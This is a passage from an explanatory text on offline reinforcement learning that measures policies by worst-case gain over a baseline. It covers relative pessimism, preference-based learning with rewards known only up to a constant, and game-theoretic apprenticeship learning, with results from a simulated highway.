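If β is zero, the estimates don't have to fit the recorded rewards at all. An absolutely pessimistic method then can't learn anything from the data, but a relatively pessimistic one can still copy the baseline, because the baseline's gain over itself is zero under any estimates. As β rises, the records rule out more of the pessimistic estimates, and the policy can depart further from the baseline. Cheng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the resulting policy is never worse than the baseline for any β. The proof assumes that the true values are among the possible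 estimates and that the baseline is among the available policies.

This matters in practice because a good setting is hard to choose without trying out the policy. In one simulated robot task, the method beat the baseline for values of β from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism worked only in a narrow range.

Cheng and colleagues also tested both kinds of pessimism on 24 standard sets of records. The final policies scored higher under relative pessimism on 17 sets, lower on 5 and the same on 2. But the relatively pessimistic policies scored below the policy that produced the records on 10 of the 24. The worst failures were on records from human demonstrations or from programs imitating them. On one such task, the original behaviour scored 207.8 and the learned policy 53.1. The researchers suspect that no policy their method could represent matched the original behaviour, which would break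 the second assumption.

*Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) allows any baseline, including one that did not produce the records. Its example is a row of five squares. An agent starts in the middle and receives a reward of 0.1 at the left end or 1 at the right end. All the records show it going left, but the baseline always goes right. Most offline methods would have the agent go left, because the records show only that. The agent goes right under max-min gain, because the reward at the right end might be 1, in which case going left would receive 0.9 less than the baseline.

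That is the best choice in this example, but the agent did not learn this from the records. If the right end gave no reward, the agent would still go right and miss the 0.1 it could have had. As with the clinic, the method protects the baseline it is given, whether good or bad.

### Rewards known only up to a constant

Until now, the clinic has known how to score each outcome, but sometimes an analyst has to infer the scores by asking people which of two outcomes they prefer. Suppose patients compare two complete courses of treatment, *h* and *h*′. In the usual model, the probability that a patient prefers *h* depends only on the difference in reward, *r*(*h*) − *r*(*h*′). In a common version, a difference of 1 means about 73% of patients prefer *h*.

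The comparisons do not reveal the level of the rewards. Rewards of 1 and 0 predict the same answers as 101 and 100, or −99 and −100. For any constant *k*,

[*r*(*h*) + *k*] − [*r*(*h*′) + *k*] = *r*(*h*) − *r*(*h*′).

If the ambiguity set contains a reward function *r*, it must therefore also contain *r* + *k* for every *k*. Adding *k* to the reward for every course of treatment changes each policy's welfare by *k*. Because *k* can be as negative as we like, no policy has a lowest possible welfare, and pure max-min cannot rank them. The gain over a baseline is still well defined because *k* cancels out of it, as the damage from the flu outbreak did. It also cancels out of regret, so minimax regret works too. Requiring rewards to lie between, say, 0 and 1 would let pure max-min rank policies, but each reward function's position within that range would still be arbitrary and could determine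 which policy is chosen.

The analyst has to add the constant *k* once per complete course of treatment. If they added it to each day's reward instead, a policy that kept patients in treatment ten days longer would gain an extra 10*k*, and the constant would not cancel.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) use this idea in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They find the reward function that best explains the recorded preferences, keep all functions that explain the preferences nearly as well, and choose the policy with the largest worst-case gain over a reference policy across these functions. They recommend using one of the policies that generated the compared courses as the reference. With high probability, the chosen policy is then at least as good as the reference.

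Zhan and colleagues note that Cheng and colleagues subtract a baseline for a different reason, to protect against doing worse than before. Cheng and colleagues could have measured a policy's welfare directly, whereas an analyst who has only comparisons must subtract something, even if nobody cares about protecting the reference policy.

Learning from comparisons of complete courses also requires broader data. Suppose that at each of 20 steps, a good policy's choices are twice as common under that policy as in the records. The full sequence of choices could then be 2²⁰, or about a million, times rarer in the records. Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of each step is not enough to learn a good policy from such comparisons. The exact calculation is hard in general, so their practical version replaces the strict limit on reward functions with a penalty for fitting the preferences badly.

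Later work still relies on a reference policy. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it essential for the same reason. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses expert demonstrations to find a set of policies that very probably includes the expert's, then uses people's comparisons to choose within that set. More demonstrations make the set smaller, so the method needs fewer comparisons.

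### Learning from an expert

An expert can also serve as the baseline when nobody has compared any outcomes. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire study a learner that watches an expert without knowing the reward. The learner knows which features of a situation are good, such as speed or avoiding collisions, but not how much each one matters. The reward is a weighted average of these features, so each possible set of weights is a state.

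The worst-case gain is the learner's smallest improvement over the expert on any single feature, because a weighted average is lowest when all the weight falls on its smallest term. If some policy beats the expert on every feature, the learner will surpass the expert whatever the true weights are.

If the learner does not know whether a feature is good or bad, it can include both the feature and its negative. Raising one then lowers the other by the same amount, so any change makes one of them worse. If the learner does this for every feature, the largest worst-case gain is zero, and the learner can only match the expert.

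The calculation is much easier here than with uncertain transition probabilities. The learner starts with equal weights on the features, finds the best policy for those weights, and then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy did worst relative to the expert. It repeats this many times and then chooses at random among the policies it found. Each round solves an ordinary decision problem with a known reward, and the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

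Syed and Schapire tested the method in a simulation of a three-lane highway, in which the features were speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Expert | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fast | Expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Learner | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad | Expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Learner | Medium | 0 | 0 |
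| None | Learner | Medium | 0 | 0 |

An earlier method that aimed to match the expert reproduced both experts' collision rates. The new learner beat the bad expert on all three features, so it was better whatever the features' weights were.

The fast expert already drove at top speed, so no policy could improve on that feature, and the largest worst-case gain was zero. The learner could also have achieved this by copying the expert. Halving the collisions was a real improvement, but a policy could maximize the worst-case gain without it.

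With no expert, the learner used pure max-min and avoided all collisions by driving at medium speed. When the fast expert was its baseline, slowing down would have had a negative worst-case gain, because the reward might have depended only on speed. The learner therefore kept the expert's speed and continued to crash once every two seconds.
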